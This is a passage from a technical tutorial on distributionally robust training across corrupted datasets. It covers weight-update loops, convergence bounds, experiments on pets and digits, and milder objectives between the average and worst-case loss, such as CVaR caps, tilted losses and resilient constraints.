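The weighted form avoids this. The loop sets the weights before it draws the batches, so Σ_i w_i · ∇l_i is an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that its mean over all possible batches is exactly Σ_i w_i · ∇L_i. The weights depend on running totals, in which much of the noise cancels. If the model stayed fixed for 1,000 steps, A's total would be 400 and B's about 380, give or take 3, so A would correctly get the larger weight.

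An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and consider the gradual weight update the key improvement in their own algorithm. Smoothing the maximum doesn't solve the problem either. Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Inside the Ball*, point out that the usual smooth substitute, the *softmax* ε′ · log Σ_i exp(L_i/ε′), is like the maximum in not being a weighted sum of the losses, so it doesn't give unbiased gradients with little computation.

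### Sampling every dataset or only one

The optimiser of Sagawa and colleagues draws a single dataset at random in each step, with equal probabilities. It raises only that dataset's weight and multiplies the gradient step by the weight. For convex losses they prove that the averaged model's expected excess over the minimax value is at most

2m · √(10(B_θ² · B_∇² + B_ℓ² · ln m)/T)

where B_θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, analyse the loop that draws one example from every dataset in each step, and their bound has the same form without the factor m.

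If each step samples only one of the m datasets, each dataset's loss has to be multiplied by m when it is sampled, which adds noise. The optimiser then needs m² times as many steps as it would if it sampled every dataset at each step. Each step uses one example instead of m, so by these bounds the total number of examples is m times as large, or 40 times for 40 corruptions. Sampling every dataset takes on the order of m · ln m/ε² examples to get within ε of the minimax value, and no method can do better than m/ε², up to a constant.

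Zhang, Bai and colleagues also show how to reach the lower count with one example per step. They draw dataset i with probability w_i, so the model's gradient needs no rescaling. The weight update is harder because each step gives a loss for only one dataset and the others must be estimated, as in a multi-armed bandit problem. The standard estimate divides the observed loss by the probability of the draw, which multiplies a single noisy loss by 100 when w_i = 0.01. Their update divides by w_i + γ instead. With γ = 0.04, this would reduce the factor to 20 but introduce a slight bias.

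Another way to use fewer examples is to measure all m losses once and reuse them for several steps. They found an error in an earlier analysis of this idea: after two steps the model depends on the reused examples, so the losses on them are biased.

The one-example methods are unnecessary when there are only a few corruptions. A batch of 200 images can hold 50 of each of four kinds, and Qian and colleagues divide their batches equally among the datasets in this way. Drawing examples according to the weights would only add noise. With hundreds of datasets, an equal division is no longer practical, and the one-example methods become more useful.

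### How fast the loop converges

For convex losses, Qian and colleagues prove that averaging the parameters of all T models gives a worst-case loss within order 1/√T of the minimax value.

Neural network losses are smooth at best, not convex, and the guarantee then concerns two other quantities. One is the mean squared gradient of the weighted loss over the run. The other is how far the weights fall short of the best fixed weights in hindsight. Write the step sizes as η_θ = T^(−a) and η_w = T^(−b). Ignoring constants, the bound on the squared gradient is the sum of

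- T^(a−1), for working off the initial loss
- T^(a−b), for the drift of the weights, which keeps changing the loss that the model is descending
- T^(−a), for the noise in the gradients

and the bound on the shortfall is T^(b−1) + T^(−b). Three of the exponents limit the rate: b − a, a and 1 − b. They add up to one, so the smallest can't exceed 1/3. The choice a = 1/3 and b = 2/3 attains this, and both quantities then shrink as T^(−1/3). The weights have to move much more slowly than the model. For a million steps the two sizes are 0.01 and 0.0001, before constants.

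The convergence rate improves if a penalty keeps the dataset weights near a chosen prior, such as equal weights. With a squared-distance penalty, the squared gradient shrinks as √(log T/T) and the shortfall as log T/T. Reducing the squared gradient to 0.01 takes about a million steps without the penalty and about 117,000 with it, again ignoring constants. But the penalty changes the objective, so the faster rate applies to a somewhat different problem.

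Qian and colleagues also consider a method that measures every loss exactly and puts all the weight on the worst dataset at each step. They derive that the gradient of the worst-case loss itself shrinks at a rate of 1/√T. This can't hold where the worst-case loss has a kink. In the running example, the magnitude of the slope is at least 1.27 everywhere, even at the solution, so no method could bring it to zero.

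### What a stationary point promises

A point where the gradient is zero is called *stationary*. A stationary pair of model and dataset weights solves the minimax problem if the losses are convex, but for a neural network it may be far from a solution. For example, the digit network with every parameter set to zero gives each digit a probability of 1/10 on every image. All component losses are then ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so the dataset weights don't change. If the ten digits are equally common, the gradient with respect to the parameters is also zero. The pair is therefore stationary, even though the network can't tell the digits apart. Training starts from random parameters and doesn't usually end at this point, but the convergence theorem doesn't rule it out.

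The theorem also bounds averages over the run, so, like the guarantee of Chen and colleagues, it gives no assurance about the last model.

*A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stationarity. A model and a set of dataset weights satisfy *game stationarity* if, to first order, neither a change in the model nor a change in the weights brings an improvement. *Optimisation stationarity* concerns only the model. Because the worst-case loss can have kinks, this definition uses a smoothed version, whose value at θ is the minimum over θ′ of the worst-case loss at θ′ plus L · ‖θ′ − θ‖², where L limits how fast the gradients change. In the running example, the smoothed function is flat at θ ≈ 0.634, as desired. Neither kind of stationarity rules out the all-zero network.

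### Experiments on pets and digits

Qian and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of datasets. The first task was to sort pet photographs from ImageNet and the smaller VGG collection of cats and dogs into 24 classes, using a ResNet18 network already trained on ImageNet. The second was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST and digits from street photographs of house numbers in SVHN. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

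| Training | ImageNet pets | VGG pets | MNIST | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First dataset of the pair only | 89.92 | 80.44 | 98.81 | 29.58 |
| Second dataset of the pair only | 77.92 | 86.85 | 68.25 | 91.84 |
| Uniform mixture | 88.50 | 89.85 | 98.74 | 91.33 |
| In rounds, 100 steps each | 88.92 | 89.99 | not tested | not tested |
| Single run | 89.42 | 89.35 | 98.13 | 92.14 |

Most of the benefit comes from simply training on both datasets. Compared with the uniform mixture, the single run raised the lower of the two datasets' accuracies by 0.85 percentage points on the pets and 0.81 on the digits. On SVHN, this was about 210 fewer errors among 26,032 test images. On MNIST, the error rate rose from 1.26% to 1.87%, or 61 more errors among 10,000 images. The trade-off is clearer in the training losses, which on the pets were 0.17 and 0.05 with the uniform mixture and 0.12 and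 0.11 with the single run.

These gains are small, and Qian and colleagues don't report how much the results vary over repeated runs. The single-run results also come from the version that penalises unequal weights, so they don't test the loop without that penalty.

A third experiment, closer to the problem of known corruptions, added random noise of four strengths to the ImageNet pets. The standard deviations were 0, 4, 8 and 12 in one version and 0, 10, 20 and 30 in another. The single run lowered the highest of the four training losses in both versions and left the lowest almost unchanged.

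### The cost of minimising a maximum of convex losses

The computation this problem requires is best understood for convex losses. Carmon and colleagues count *queries*, each of which computes one loss and its gradient at one point. For N losses that may have kinks but whose slopes are at most 1, with a solution within distance 1 of the starting point, older methods need on the order of Nε^(−2) queries to get within ε of the minimum. Their method needs about Nε^(−2/3) + ε^(−8/3), and they prove that the first term can't be lower, apart from logarithmic factors.

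Their method works around the lack of unbiased gradients by optimising within one small ball at a time. It computes all N losses at the centre of a ball of radius roughly ε and derives softmax weights from them. The losses can't change much within so small a ball, so these weights remain nearly right, and sampling from them with a modest correction gives unbiased gradients of a function that has the same minimum as the softmax. The method needs about ε^(−2/3) balls and N loss evaluations for each, which explains the first term.

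For a million losses and ε = 0.01, the count falls from 10 billion to about 22 million. For four losses, it rises from 40,000 to about 215,000, because the second term doesn't depend on N. The method is meant for problems where the maximum is taken over a separate loss for each training example.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022) lowers the second term to ε^(−2) and extends the method to groups of examples. With N examples in M groups, the ball method takes about Nε^(−2/3) + ε^(−2) queries, compared with Mε^(−2) for a loop that samples from the groups. The 55,000 MNIST training images in four versions give N = 220,000 and M = 4. At ε = 0.01, the loop needs around 40,000 queries and the ball method around 4.75 million. The ball method would need fewer queries than the loop only with more than about 475 groups.

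*A Whole New Ball Game* (2023) uses the smoothness of the losses to increase the radius of the balls from order ε to order √ε, so fewer balls are needed. *Efficient Methods for Min-Max Optimization with Dual-Linear Coupling* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2026) uses the fact that the weights enter the objective linearly, and samples the losses unevenly according to how steep and how curved each one is. For n losses, this improves on recent general methods by a factor of up to √n, or two for four corruptions. It is therefore hard to improve much on the plain loop when there are few datasets and the losses are convex.

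### A faster loop for non-convex losses

There is more room for improvement with neural networks. The best known bound for plain descent-ascent with exact gradients grows as ε^(−6), where ε is the size of the remaining gradient, measured by optimisation stationarity. Zhang, Xu and So improve this to ε^(−3), and achieve ε^(−5/2) for game stationarity, using at most three gradient evaluations per step. They also prove that no method in a broad class of gradient methods can improve on these exponents.

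The method adds three things to the loop. It takes a trial step, then makes the real step with the gradients found there, which dampens cycling. It also gives the dataset weights momentum and pulls the model towards a reference point that moves along with it. On an artificial problem with 500 variables on each side, plain descent-ascent cycled without reaching the target. The new method reached it in 217 gradient evaluations, and the best of the older methods took 284.

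Another experiment used a small network of 11,978 parameters, trained on 20 MNIST digits. Each digit came in ten fixed versions, and the same set of ten weights applied to every digit, so the setup resembles training with ten corruptions. The target was a game-stationarity residual of 0.01.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain descent-ascent | 9,725 | 140.8 |
| Fewest evaluations among older methods | 6,882 | 95.5 |
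| Shortest time among older methods | 7,110 | 85.0 |
| New method | 6,099 | 71.7 |
| New method with a warm-up phase | 4,807 | 58.1 |

The new method with warm-up halves the number of evaluations compared with the plain loop. This measures the computation needed for optimisation, not test accuracy, which 20 training digits are too few to assess. The times come from single runs, and the network has kinks that the theory doesn't allow. The method can't yet replace the loop in ordinary training because it uses exact gradients over all the data, and Zhang, Xu and So leave random batches to future work.

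### Choosing step sizes and spotting trouble

For the model, a sensible start is the learning rate that works for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues tuned it there and kept it for group DRO, along with a momentum of 0.9 for the image networks. That leaves η_w. Its effect is easy to calculate in the running example, with exact gradients and η_θ = 0.1, by following a small deviation from the solution:

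| η_w | Deviation from the solution |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | shrinks by 0.8% per step |
| 0.1 | shrinks by 13% per step |
| 1 | swings back and forth about every 12 steps, shrinking by 3.5% per step |
| 2 | swings back and forth, growing by 10% per step |

The swings start to grow at η_w ≈ 1.24. The right value for a network will be different, but the pattern helps in reading a plot of the weights and component losses. If one dataset has the highest loss for thousands of steps and its weight hardly moves, η_w is too small. If the dataset with the highest loss keeps changing while the weights swing widely, η_w is too large. Swings that persist at a small η_w may mean that no fixed weights select the minimax solution, as with the sine and cosine losses. In that case, PI control or the augmented Lagrangian works better than further tuning.

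The theoretical step sizes depend on the total number of steps T. Someone who doesn't know T in advance can let both step sizes shrink as 1/√t, where t is the current step. For convex losses, Zhang, Bai and colleagues show that this slows convergence by only a logarithmic factor and that the averaged model is usable at any time.

Sometimes nearly all the weight ends up on one dataset, as it would in Słowik and Bottou's example of bad cameras. This can be correct, because the true minimax solution may put all the weight on one dataset. But if the loss on that dataset has stopped falling, it has probably reached its floor, the lowest loss the model can achieve there, and the remedy is to subtract the floor from the loss or fix the data. A penalty on the dataset weights also limits how far they concentrate on one dataset.

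A dataset whose weight has become very small takes many steps to regain it. Suppose a dataset's weight has dropped to a millionth of the largest one, and its loss then becomes 0.1 higher than any other. With η_w = 0.1, the ratio between the two weights changes by a factor of e^0.01 per step, so the smaller weight takes about 1,400 steps to catch up. Setting a minimum weight for every dataset, say 0.01, shortens this to under 500 steps.

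The final step is to select the model with the lowest worst-case loss on held-out data. For convex losses, the guarantee applies to the averaged parameters, and averaging cancels swings. In the running example, if θ alternates between 0.57 and 0.70, the worst-case losses are 0.555 and 0.490, but the worst-case loss at their midpoint is only 0.403. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so the averaged network has to be compared with the models saved during training and the last one, which may come from a point in a swing where the loss is high.

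## Objectives between the average and the worst case

In their single-run experiments, Qian and colleagues penalised unequal dataset weights, which replaced the worst-case loss with a milder objective. Several such objectives lie between the average and the maximum loss. Each has one parameter that sets how strongly training favours the worst case, but they protect against different mixtures of corruptions.

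### The Pareto front

A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other model in the class lowers one component loss without raising another. The losses of all such models form the *Pareto front*. In the running example (L₁ = θ² and L₂ = 3(1 − θ)², with θ between 0.5 and 1), every θ is Pareto optimal. The front runs from losses of 0.25 and 0.75 at θ = 0.5 to losses of 1 and 0 at θ = 1.

As θ grows, L₁ rises at a rate of 2θ and L₂ falls at a rate of 6(1 − θ). The average is lowest where the two rates are equal, at θ = 0.75. The maximum is lowest where the losses themselves are equal, at θ ≈ 0.634, whatever the rates are. From that point, increasing θ enough to raise L₁ by 0.01 would lower L₂ by about 0.017. This would lower the average but raise the maximum, because L₁ would then be the larger loss.

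### Minimax solutions that waste performance

A minimax solution isn't always on the front. Suppose the model in the running example has a second parameter φ, which affects only a third dataset:

L₃ = 0.1 + φ²

The minimax value is still about 0.402, and any φ between −0.55 and 0.55 keeps L₃ at or below it. These solutions all have the same maximum loss, although φ = 0 lowers L₃ to 0.1 without raising the loss on the other two datasets. Training with dataset weights doesn't favour φ = 0 either, because the best weight for the third dataset is zero and φ then has no gradient.

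The thorough fix is to minimise the remaining losses once the worst is fixed:

1. Find the minimax value τ.
2. Identify the datasets whose loss can't go below τ without pushing another loss above it. If the losses are convex, every dataset with a positive multiplier is one of them.
3. Require those losses to stay at or below τ, and minimise the largest of the others.
4. Repeat with the new maximum until no datasets are left.

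In the example, step 2 fixes L₁ and L₂, and step 3 gives φ = 0. In practice, training finds τ only approximately, so the limit in step 3 needs some slack, perhaps 0.01. With many datasets, stopping after one round and minimising the average loss subject to that limit takes less compute.

An even simpler fix is the minimum dataset weight from the previous section. If every dataset has a weight of at least δ, the opponent can distribute only the remaining 1 − mδ freely and will put all of it on the highest loss. The objective is then

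(1 − mδ) · worst-case loss + mδ · average loss

With four datasets and δ = 0.01, this is 96% of the maximum plus 4% of the average. In the three-dataset example, the same δ brings φ to zero but leaves θ at 0.634, because the best weights for the first two datasets are already well above δ.

### Capping the dataset weights

The slack-variable form requires every component loss to be at most ξ. A softer version lets dataset i exceed ξ by its own slack s_i, at a price of γ per unit:

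minimise ξ + γ · Σ_i s_i over θ, ξ and s

subject to L_i(θ) ≤ ξ + s_i and s_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, m

With multipliers λ_i for the loss constraints and μ_i for the constraints s_i ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

ξ · (1 − Σ_i λ_i) + Σ_i s_i · (γ − λ_i − μ_i) + Σ_i λ_i · L_i(θ)

The trainer could lower this expression without limit by changing ξ or some s_i unless both brackets are zero. The λ_i must therefore sum to one, and λ_i = γ − μ_i. Since μ_i can't be negative, no λ_i can exceed γ. This leaves the weighted loss with each dataset weight capped at γ.

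For a fixed model, the opponent gives the dataset with the highest loss a weight of γ, then does the same for the next highest, and continues until the weights sum to one. For losses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives:

| γ | Weights | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.62 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 each | 0.45 |

Setting γ = 1 gives the maximum loss, γ = 1/k gives the mean of the k largest losses, and γ = 1/m gives the average of all m losses. If γ is below 1/m, the weights can't add up to one, so the problem has no solution.

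In finance, the mean loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is called the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, at a level of 5%. Here the outcomes are m datasets with equal shares, and capping each dataset's weight at γ gives the mean loss over the worst fraction 1/(γm) of them.

With the cap γ, the objective is the highest expected loss on any mixture in which no corruption has a share above γ. Someone who is sure that no single corruption will affect more than half of the images can set γ = 1/2 and avoid sacrificing performance to protect against more extreme mixtures.

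In the running example, the multipliers at the minimax solution are 0.634 and 0.366, so any cap above 0.634 has no effect. A cap of 0.6 moves the solution to θ ≈ 0.667, with losses of 0.444 and 0.333. A cap of 0.55 moves it to θ ≈ 0.711, with losses of 0.505 and 0.251.

Capping the weights requires only a small addition to the multiplicative update. After each update, the algorithm reduces any weight above γ to γ and scales up the others proportionally so that the weights sum to one. It repeats this step if another weight now exceeds the cap. With γ = 0.4, weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.4, 0.3, 0.225 and 0.075.

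Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, prove a similar equivalence for constraints on single examples. They minimise an average loss while keeping another loss below a limit at almost every data point. Clipping the multipliers at γ gives the dual of a problem in which each point can exceed its limit, with a penalty of γ per unit of excess. A program therefore only has to clip the multipliers and doesn't need to store the slacks, which are the amounts by which points may exceed their limits.

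One of their examples shows why a cap might be useful. The task is to minimise (θ − 1)² while keeping θ at or below x for almost every x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to zero, the rarest points force the solution to be θ = 0. If x is uniformly distributed, a cap of γ changes the solution to θ = 2/(2 + γ). A cap of 18 gives θ = 0.1, which exceeds the limit for a tenth of the data. When Boero and colleagues fitted a polynomial to noisy samples of a sine wave, a cap of 1.3 relaxed the limits at a small fraction of the points and gave a smoother curve.

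### Ignoring the worst few corruptions

CVaR still counts the highest losses in full. If the loss of 0.9 rises to 9, the mean of the two largest losses rises from 0.7 to 4.75. A *quantile* objective does not depend on the size of the losses above a chosen rank. For example, the second largest loss is 0.5 in both cases.

Minimising a high quantile of the loss makes sense when there are many corruptions and failing on a few is acceptable. A designer might draw 1,000 random combinations of noise, shrinkage and background, and minimise the value that the model's loss stays below on 95% of them. In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed such an objective for random changes to a single input and called it *probabilistically robust learning*. Eastwood and colleagues applied the idea to whole distributions in the same year and called it *quantile risk minimisation*. *Chance constraints*, a related tool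 from operations research, have to hold only with a given probability. Boero and colleagues mention portfolio optimisation as a natural use for them.

With a short list of corruptions, minimising a quantile of the losses is dangerous, because the result of training determines which corruption is ignored. In the running example, ignoring the larger of the two losses means minimising the smaller one. The solution is θ = 1, where L₂ is zero and L₁ is 1, its highest possible value. If one corruption on the list doesn't matter, removing it by hand is safer.

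Quantiles are also hard to optimise because a quantile of convex losses may not be convex. CVaR, the mean of the k largest losses, is never below the k-th largest, so minimising it lowers an upper bound on the quantile.

### Replacing the cap with an exponential

The capped objective has kinks wherever two losses change rank. A smooth alternative is the softmax from the previous section, with a mean in place of the sum:

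(1/t) · log[(1/m) · Σ_i exp(t · L_i)]

for t > 0. It comes from giving the opponent a penalty for unequal weights instead of a cap. The penalty uses the *relative entropy* Σ_i w_i · log(m · w_i), which is zero for equal weights and log m when one dataset has all the weight. The opponent then maximises

Σ_i w_i · L_i − (1/t) · Σ_i w_i · log(m · w_i)

over the simplex. Setting the derivative for each w_i equal to a common constant gives weights proportional to exp(t · L_i). With Z for the sum of these exponentials, w_i = exp(t · L_i)/Z, so

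log(m · w_i) = log m + t · L_i − log Z

Substituting this into the penalty cancels the weighted loss and leaves (log Z − log m)/t, which is the formula above.

For the same four losses, t = 5 gives exponentials of about 90.0, 12.2, 4.5 and 1.6. Their mean is 27.1, whose logarithm is 3.30, and dividing by t gives an objective of 0.66. The weights are 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The objective is 0.495 at t = 1 and 0.831 at t = 20.

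*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) introduced this objective for general use in machine learning. The paper shows that t = 0 gives the model with the lowest average loss and t → ∞ gives the minimax solution. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) notes that the objective's value increases with t, and links the version with expected values to the *entropic risk* of decision theory, which dates from 1972.

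Two approximations help in choosing t. For small t, the objective is close to the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the component losses. The variance here is 0.0875, so t = 1 should give about 0.494, close to the exact 0.495. For large t, the objective is at most (log m)/t below the maximum component loss. With four datasets (m = 4), getting within 0.01 of the maximum could take a t of about 139.

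Large values of t make training harder. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a class of smooth, convex losses, the objective's maximum curvature grows in proportion to t, so gradient steps have to shrink. Training with their code took two to three times as long as ordinary training in the cases they tried.

They mostly apply the formula to single training examples, where negative values of t are also useful because they reduce the influence of examples with high losses, much as Huber's loss does in robust statistics. A hierarchical version of the method can handle data with both noisy samples and imbalanced classes. With corrupted datasets, a designer could use a negative t within each dataset to discount wrong labels, and a positive t across the datasets.

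Multiplicative weights have the same exponential form but use running totals instead of current losses. After T rounds, the weight of dataset i is proportional to exp(ηT · its mean loss so far). The rule therefore acts like a tilt that keeps growing during training, so it approaches the maximum, while a fixed t stops short of it. In the running example, t = 5 gives θ ≈ 0.660 and losses of 0.435 and 0.348. No finite t reaches θ ≈ 0.634, but any cap above 0.634 does.

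With a fixed t, weights calculated from single batches would favour datasets with noisy losses, so it is better to calculate them from a moving average.

The expected loss on a mixture with weights w is at most the objective plus 1/t times the relative entropy of w. The objective alone can be lower than the loss. If 70% of the images have the corruption with a loss of 0.9 and the other three kinds make up 10% each, the relative entropy is 0.446. At t = 5, the bound is 0.66 + 0.09 = 0.75, and the expected loss is 0.72, which is above the objective of 0.66.

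### Using a prior or a squared penalty

*Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains* replaces equal starting weights with a prior q, which can reflect how popular or important each domain is. With relative entropy as the penalty, the mean inside the logarithm becomes Σ_i q_i · exp(t · L_i). If the designer expects the worst corruption to affect 10% of images and the others 30% each, the objective at t = 5 falls from 0.66 to 0.53, though the worst corruption still has 62% of the weight.

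A corruption with a prior of zero never gains any weight under this penalty, however high its loss. The paper therefore also considers the squared distance from the prior and the optimal-transport distance, which measures how much weight must move between domains and how far.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, use the squared distance with equal weights as the prior. Their opponent maximises

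Σ_i w_i · L_i − (ρ/2) · Σ_i (w_i − 1/m)²

As long as no weight would be negative, the solution is

w_i = 1/m + (L_i − average loss)/ρ

With ρ = 2, the four losses have weights of 0.475, 0.275, 0.175 and 0.075. As ρ grows, the weights approach 1/4 each. When ρ is no larger than the gap between the two highest losses, which is 0.4 here, all the weight goes to the highest loss. The exponential always gives every dataset some weight, so the squared penalty is the better choice for reaching the exact maximum with a finite setting.

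Wang and colleagues introduced the penalty because putting all the weight on one loss makes training unstable. They also interpret the final weights as a measure of each domain's difficulty. This is reasonable for a convex problem, but the weights also depend on the scale of the losses, so a dataset measured in larger units looks harder than it is.

### Minimising the average under a bound on each loss

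All these parameters control weights, whereas a designer often has a requirement in mind, such as a loss of at most 0.5 on any corruption. The direct way to express it is

minimise (1/m) · Σ_i L_i(θ)

subject to L_i(θ) ≤ c_i for i = 1, …, m

The multipliers no longer have to sum to one, because each is an addition to the basic weight of 1/m. In the running example, with the same bound c on both losses, the solutions are:

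| Bound c | θ | L₁ | L₂ | Average loss | Multiplier of L₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.257 | 0.379 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.671 | 0.450 | 0.325 | 0.388 | 0.24 |
| 0.41 | 0.640 | 0.410 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.34 |

At c = 0.45, the multiplier of 0.24 means that lowering the bound by 0.01 raises the average loss by about 0.0024.

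When no outside requirement sets the bounds, one of several ways to choose them is to start from the errors of an ordinarily trained model. Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024), in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, did this for models that predict many future time steps at once, treating each step's error as one component loss. They used the same bound for every step, based it on the ordinary model's errors, and tried six levels. Across eight model designs and nine datasets, they report that the error varied less from step to step, with a similar average. These results use the best of the six levels in each setting, so a single level chosen in advance may do less well.

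Another way to set the bound is to find the minimax value and add a margin to it. In the running example, a 10% margin gives a bound of 0.442 and an average loss of 0.389, about 3% lower than at the minimax solution. If the datasets differ in how noisy they are, the margin should be added to each dataset's floor instead, as in minimax regret.

Bounds that are too strict leave no solution. Suppose both bounds are 0.35, below the minimax value of 0.402. If the model is retrained exactly after each multiplier update, θ settles near 0.641, where the sum of the squared violations is smallest. L₁ then exceeds its bound by 0.061 and L₂ by 0.037. Both violations persist, so both multipliers keep growing, which is the warning sign mentioned earlier.

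This sign may appear only once the bounds are impossible to meet. In the table, the multiplier of L₁ is only 0.34 when the bound is 0.41, just above the lowest achievable value. The sign appears earlier when a bound approaches the lowest loss achievable on its dataset alone. If θ can range from 0 to 1 and only L₁ has a bound, the multiplier is already 13 at a bound of 0.01 and grows without limit as the bound approaches zero.

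### Relaxing the bounds at a price

Someone who can't tell in advance which bounds are realistic can let training adjust them. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, give each constraint a relaxation u_i ≥ 0 and charge a cost h(u) for it:

minimise (1/m) · Σ_i L_i(θ) + h(u) over θ and u

subject to L_i(θ) ≤ c_i + u_i for i = 1, …, m

The cost is zero without relaxation and rises with every u_i. Relaxing a bound slightly lowers the best average loss at a rate of λ_i and raises the cost at the rate at which h grows. At the best positive relaxation, the two rates are equal:

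∂h/∂u_i = λ_i

With h(u) = (β/2) · Σ_i u_i², the relaxation is u_i = λ_i/β, so the bounds that are hardest to meet are relaxed the most. Hounie and colleagues prove that such a balance exists when the best achievable objective is a convex function of the relaxations, which holds for convex losses. If h is strictly convex, the balance is unique.

With the impossible bounds of 0.35 and β = 10, the running example has a solution at θ ≈ 0.647. The losses L₁ and L₂ are 0.419 and 0.373, the relaxations are 0.069 and 0.023, and the multipliers are 0.69 and 0.23. With β = 1, relaxing the bounds is penalised less, and the solution moves to θ ≈ 0.701, where L₂ meets its bound and L₁ rises to 0.491.

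If the penalty for relaxing a bound is instead a constant γ per unit, no multiplier can exceed γ, which is the same cap as before. Every relaxed bound has a multiplier of exactly γ, which is equivalent to adding γ · L_i to the objective. With the quadratic penalty, the rate rises as the relaxation grows, so large violations are harder to justify. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) derives the same balance between gain and penalty for fine-tuning language models with a constraint on each training example.

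The training loop needs one extra line. After the gradient step on the model,

u_i ← max(0, u_i − η_u · (∂h/∂u_i − λ_i))

where η_u is the step size for the relaxations. Each multiplier then rises or falls depending on whether its loss is above or below c_i + u_i.

Hounie and colleagues tested this on federated learning, where each device's loss had to stay close to the average over all devices. The devices held different proportions of the classes, and the relaxations were largest for devices with many examples from minority classes. To compare relaxed with fixed bounds, they ranked the devices by accuracy under each method and compared devices of equal rank. On the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, in the less imbalanced setting, relaxed bounds gave higher accuracy at 92% of ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points, but the largest drop was 23.3 points. Relaxed bounds can thus undo much of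 the protection for the devices that are hardest to serve.

Another experiment is closer to training on corrupted images. It used versions of MNIST in which every digit was randomly rotated, shifted or resized. The constraints limited the average loss under the worst rotation, shift and rescaling of each image to 0.1, although most versions contained only one of these alterations. On the shifted digits, fixed bounds lowered accuracy from 94.64% to 93.74%, while resilient training reached 95.21%. Resilient training beat fixed bounds by between 0.12 and 1.47 points on all five versions, including the original digits. The bounds were relaxed much less for the alteration that was in the data. The experiment shows that relaxation can correct badly chosen bounds. Because each accuracy is for one version of the dataset, it doesn't measure how low the worst of several losses can go.

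### Training to a target when the size of the shift is unknown

Fixed bounds treat mild and severe corruptions alike. *Robust satisficing* starts from a target loss c for the training distribution and lets the loss rise above it in proportion to the size of the shift. It looks for the model with the smallest k such that

expected loss under P ≤ c + k · (distance of P from the training data)

for every distribution P. For a list of corruptions, a similar rule would give dataset i the bound c + k · d_i, where d_i measures its severity, and minimise k.

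In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with minimising the worst loss over all distributions within a distance r of the training data. In their simplest example, the model chooses a number x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training gives x = 1, as does worst-case training with any r below 1. With a target loss of 0.6, the first approach gives x = 0.4. If z is 3 in use, the loss is 2 for x = 1 and 0.2 for x = 0.4. Without a shift, however, x = 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, compared with 0 for x = 1.

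Their error bounds favour worst-case training when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, because r can be set to that size. In a simulated stock-ordering problem with two products and 500 random directions, worst-case training usually had the lower cost. The target-based method did worse overall than even ordinary training.

If the direction of the shift is known but its size is badly underestimated, the target-based method has the better bounds. Worst-case training then protects against a set that doesn't reach the actual shift, while a small k still limits how fast the loss grows outside that set. In a simulation with ten shops and rising demand, the target-based method had the lower total cost when the assumed increase was far below the actual increase. When the assumed increase was too large, the result depended on the price of ordering stock in advance. Worst-case training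 was much too cautious when that price was low, but could be the better method when it was high.

These results are for inventory problems and for all distributions within a certain distance, so they apply only loosely to a network trained on a list of corruptions. The closest case is a corruption whose kind is known but whose strength is uncertain, such as noise that may be stronger in use than in any training image. If its strength could easily exceed the designer's guess, bounds that loosen with severity are worth trying as well as the plain maximum.

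### Choosing an objective

Each method has one main parameter, though the bounds can also differ between datasets.

| Method | Parameter | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum dataset weight | δ, from 0 (maximum) to 1/m (average) | The worst case matters most, but the other losses should not be needlessly high |
| Capped weights (CVaR) | γ, from 1 (maximum) to 1/m (average) | No corruption will have more than a known share of the data |
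| Exponential tilt | t, from 0 (average) to ∞ (maximum) | A smooth objective is needed, or rough shares are known and can serve as a prior |
| Squared penalty on weights | ρ, from 0 (maximum) to ∞ (average) | Training is unstable with the plain maximum |
| Quantile | Share of corruptions to protect | There are many random corruptions and a few failures are acceptable |
| Bound on each loss | c | There is an outside requirement that a model can meet |
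| Resilient bounds | β, the price of relaxation | The right bounds are uncertain and some may be impossible |
| Robust satisficing | Target loss c | The kind of shift is known, but it may be much larger than expected |

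## What worst-case training costs in average performance

Training for the worst case should raise the average loss, and in some experiments the increase is severe. In others the increase is too small to measure, or the model trained for the worst case is also better on average. This variation comes partly from the definitions and partly from how the distributions differ and how well training works.

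### An upper limit on the cost

Let A and W be the average and worst-case loss of the model that exactly minimises the average, and let A′ and W′ be those of an exact minimax solution. Then A ≤ A′, because no model has a lower average than the first one, and W′ ≤ W, because no model has a lower maximum than the second. An average also can't exceed the maximum, so A′ ≤ W′. Rearranging this last inequality gives

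(A′ − A) + (W − W′) ≤ W − A

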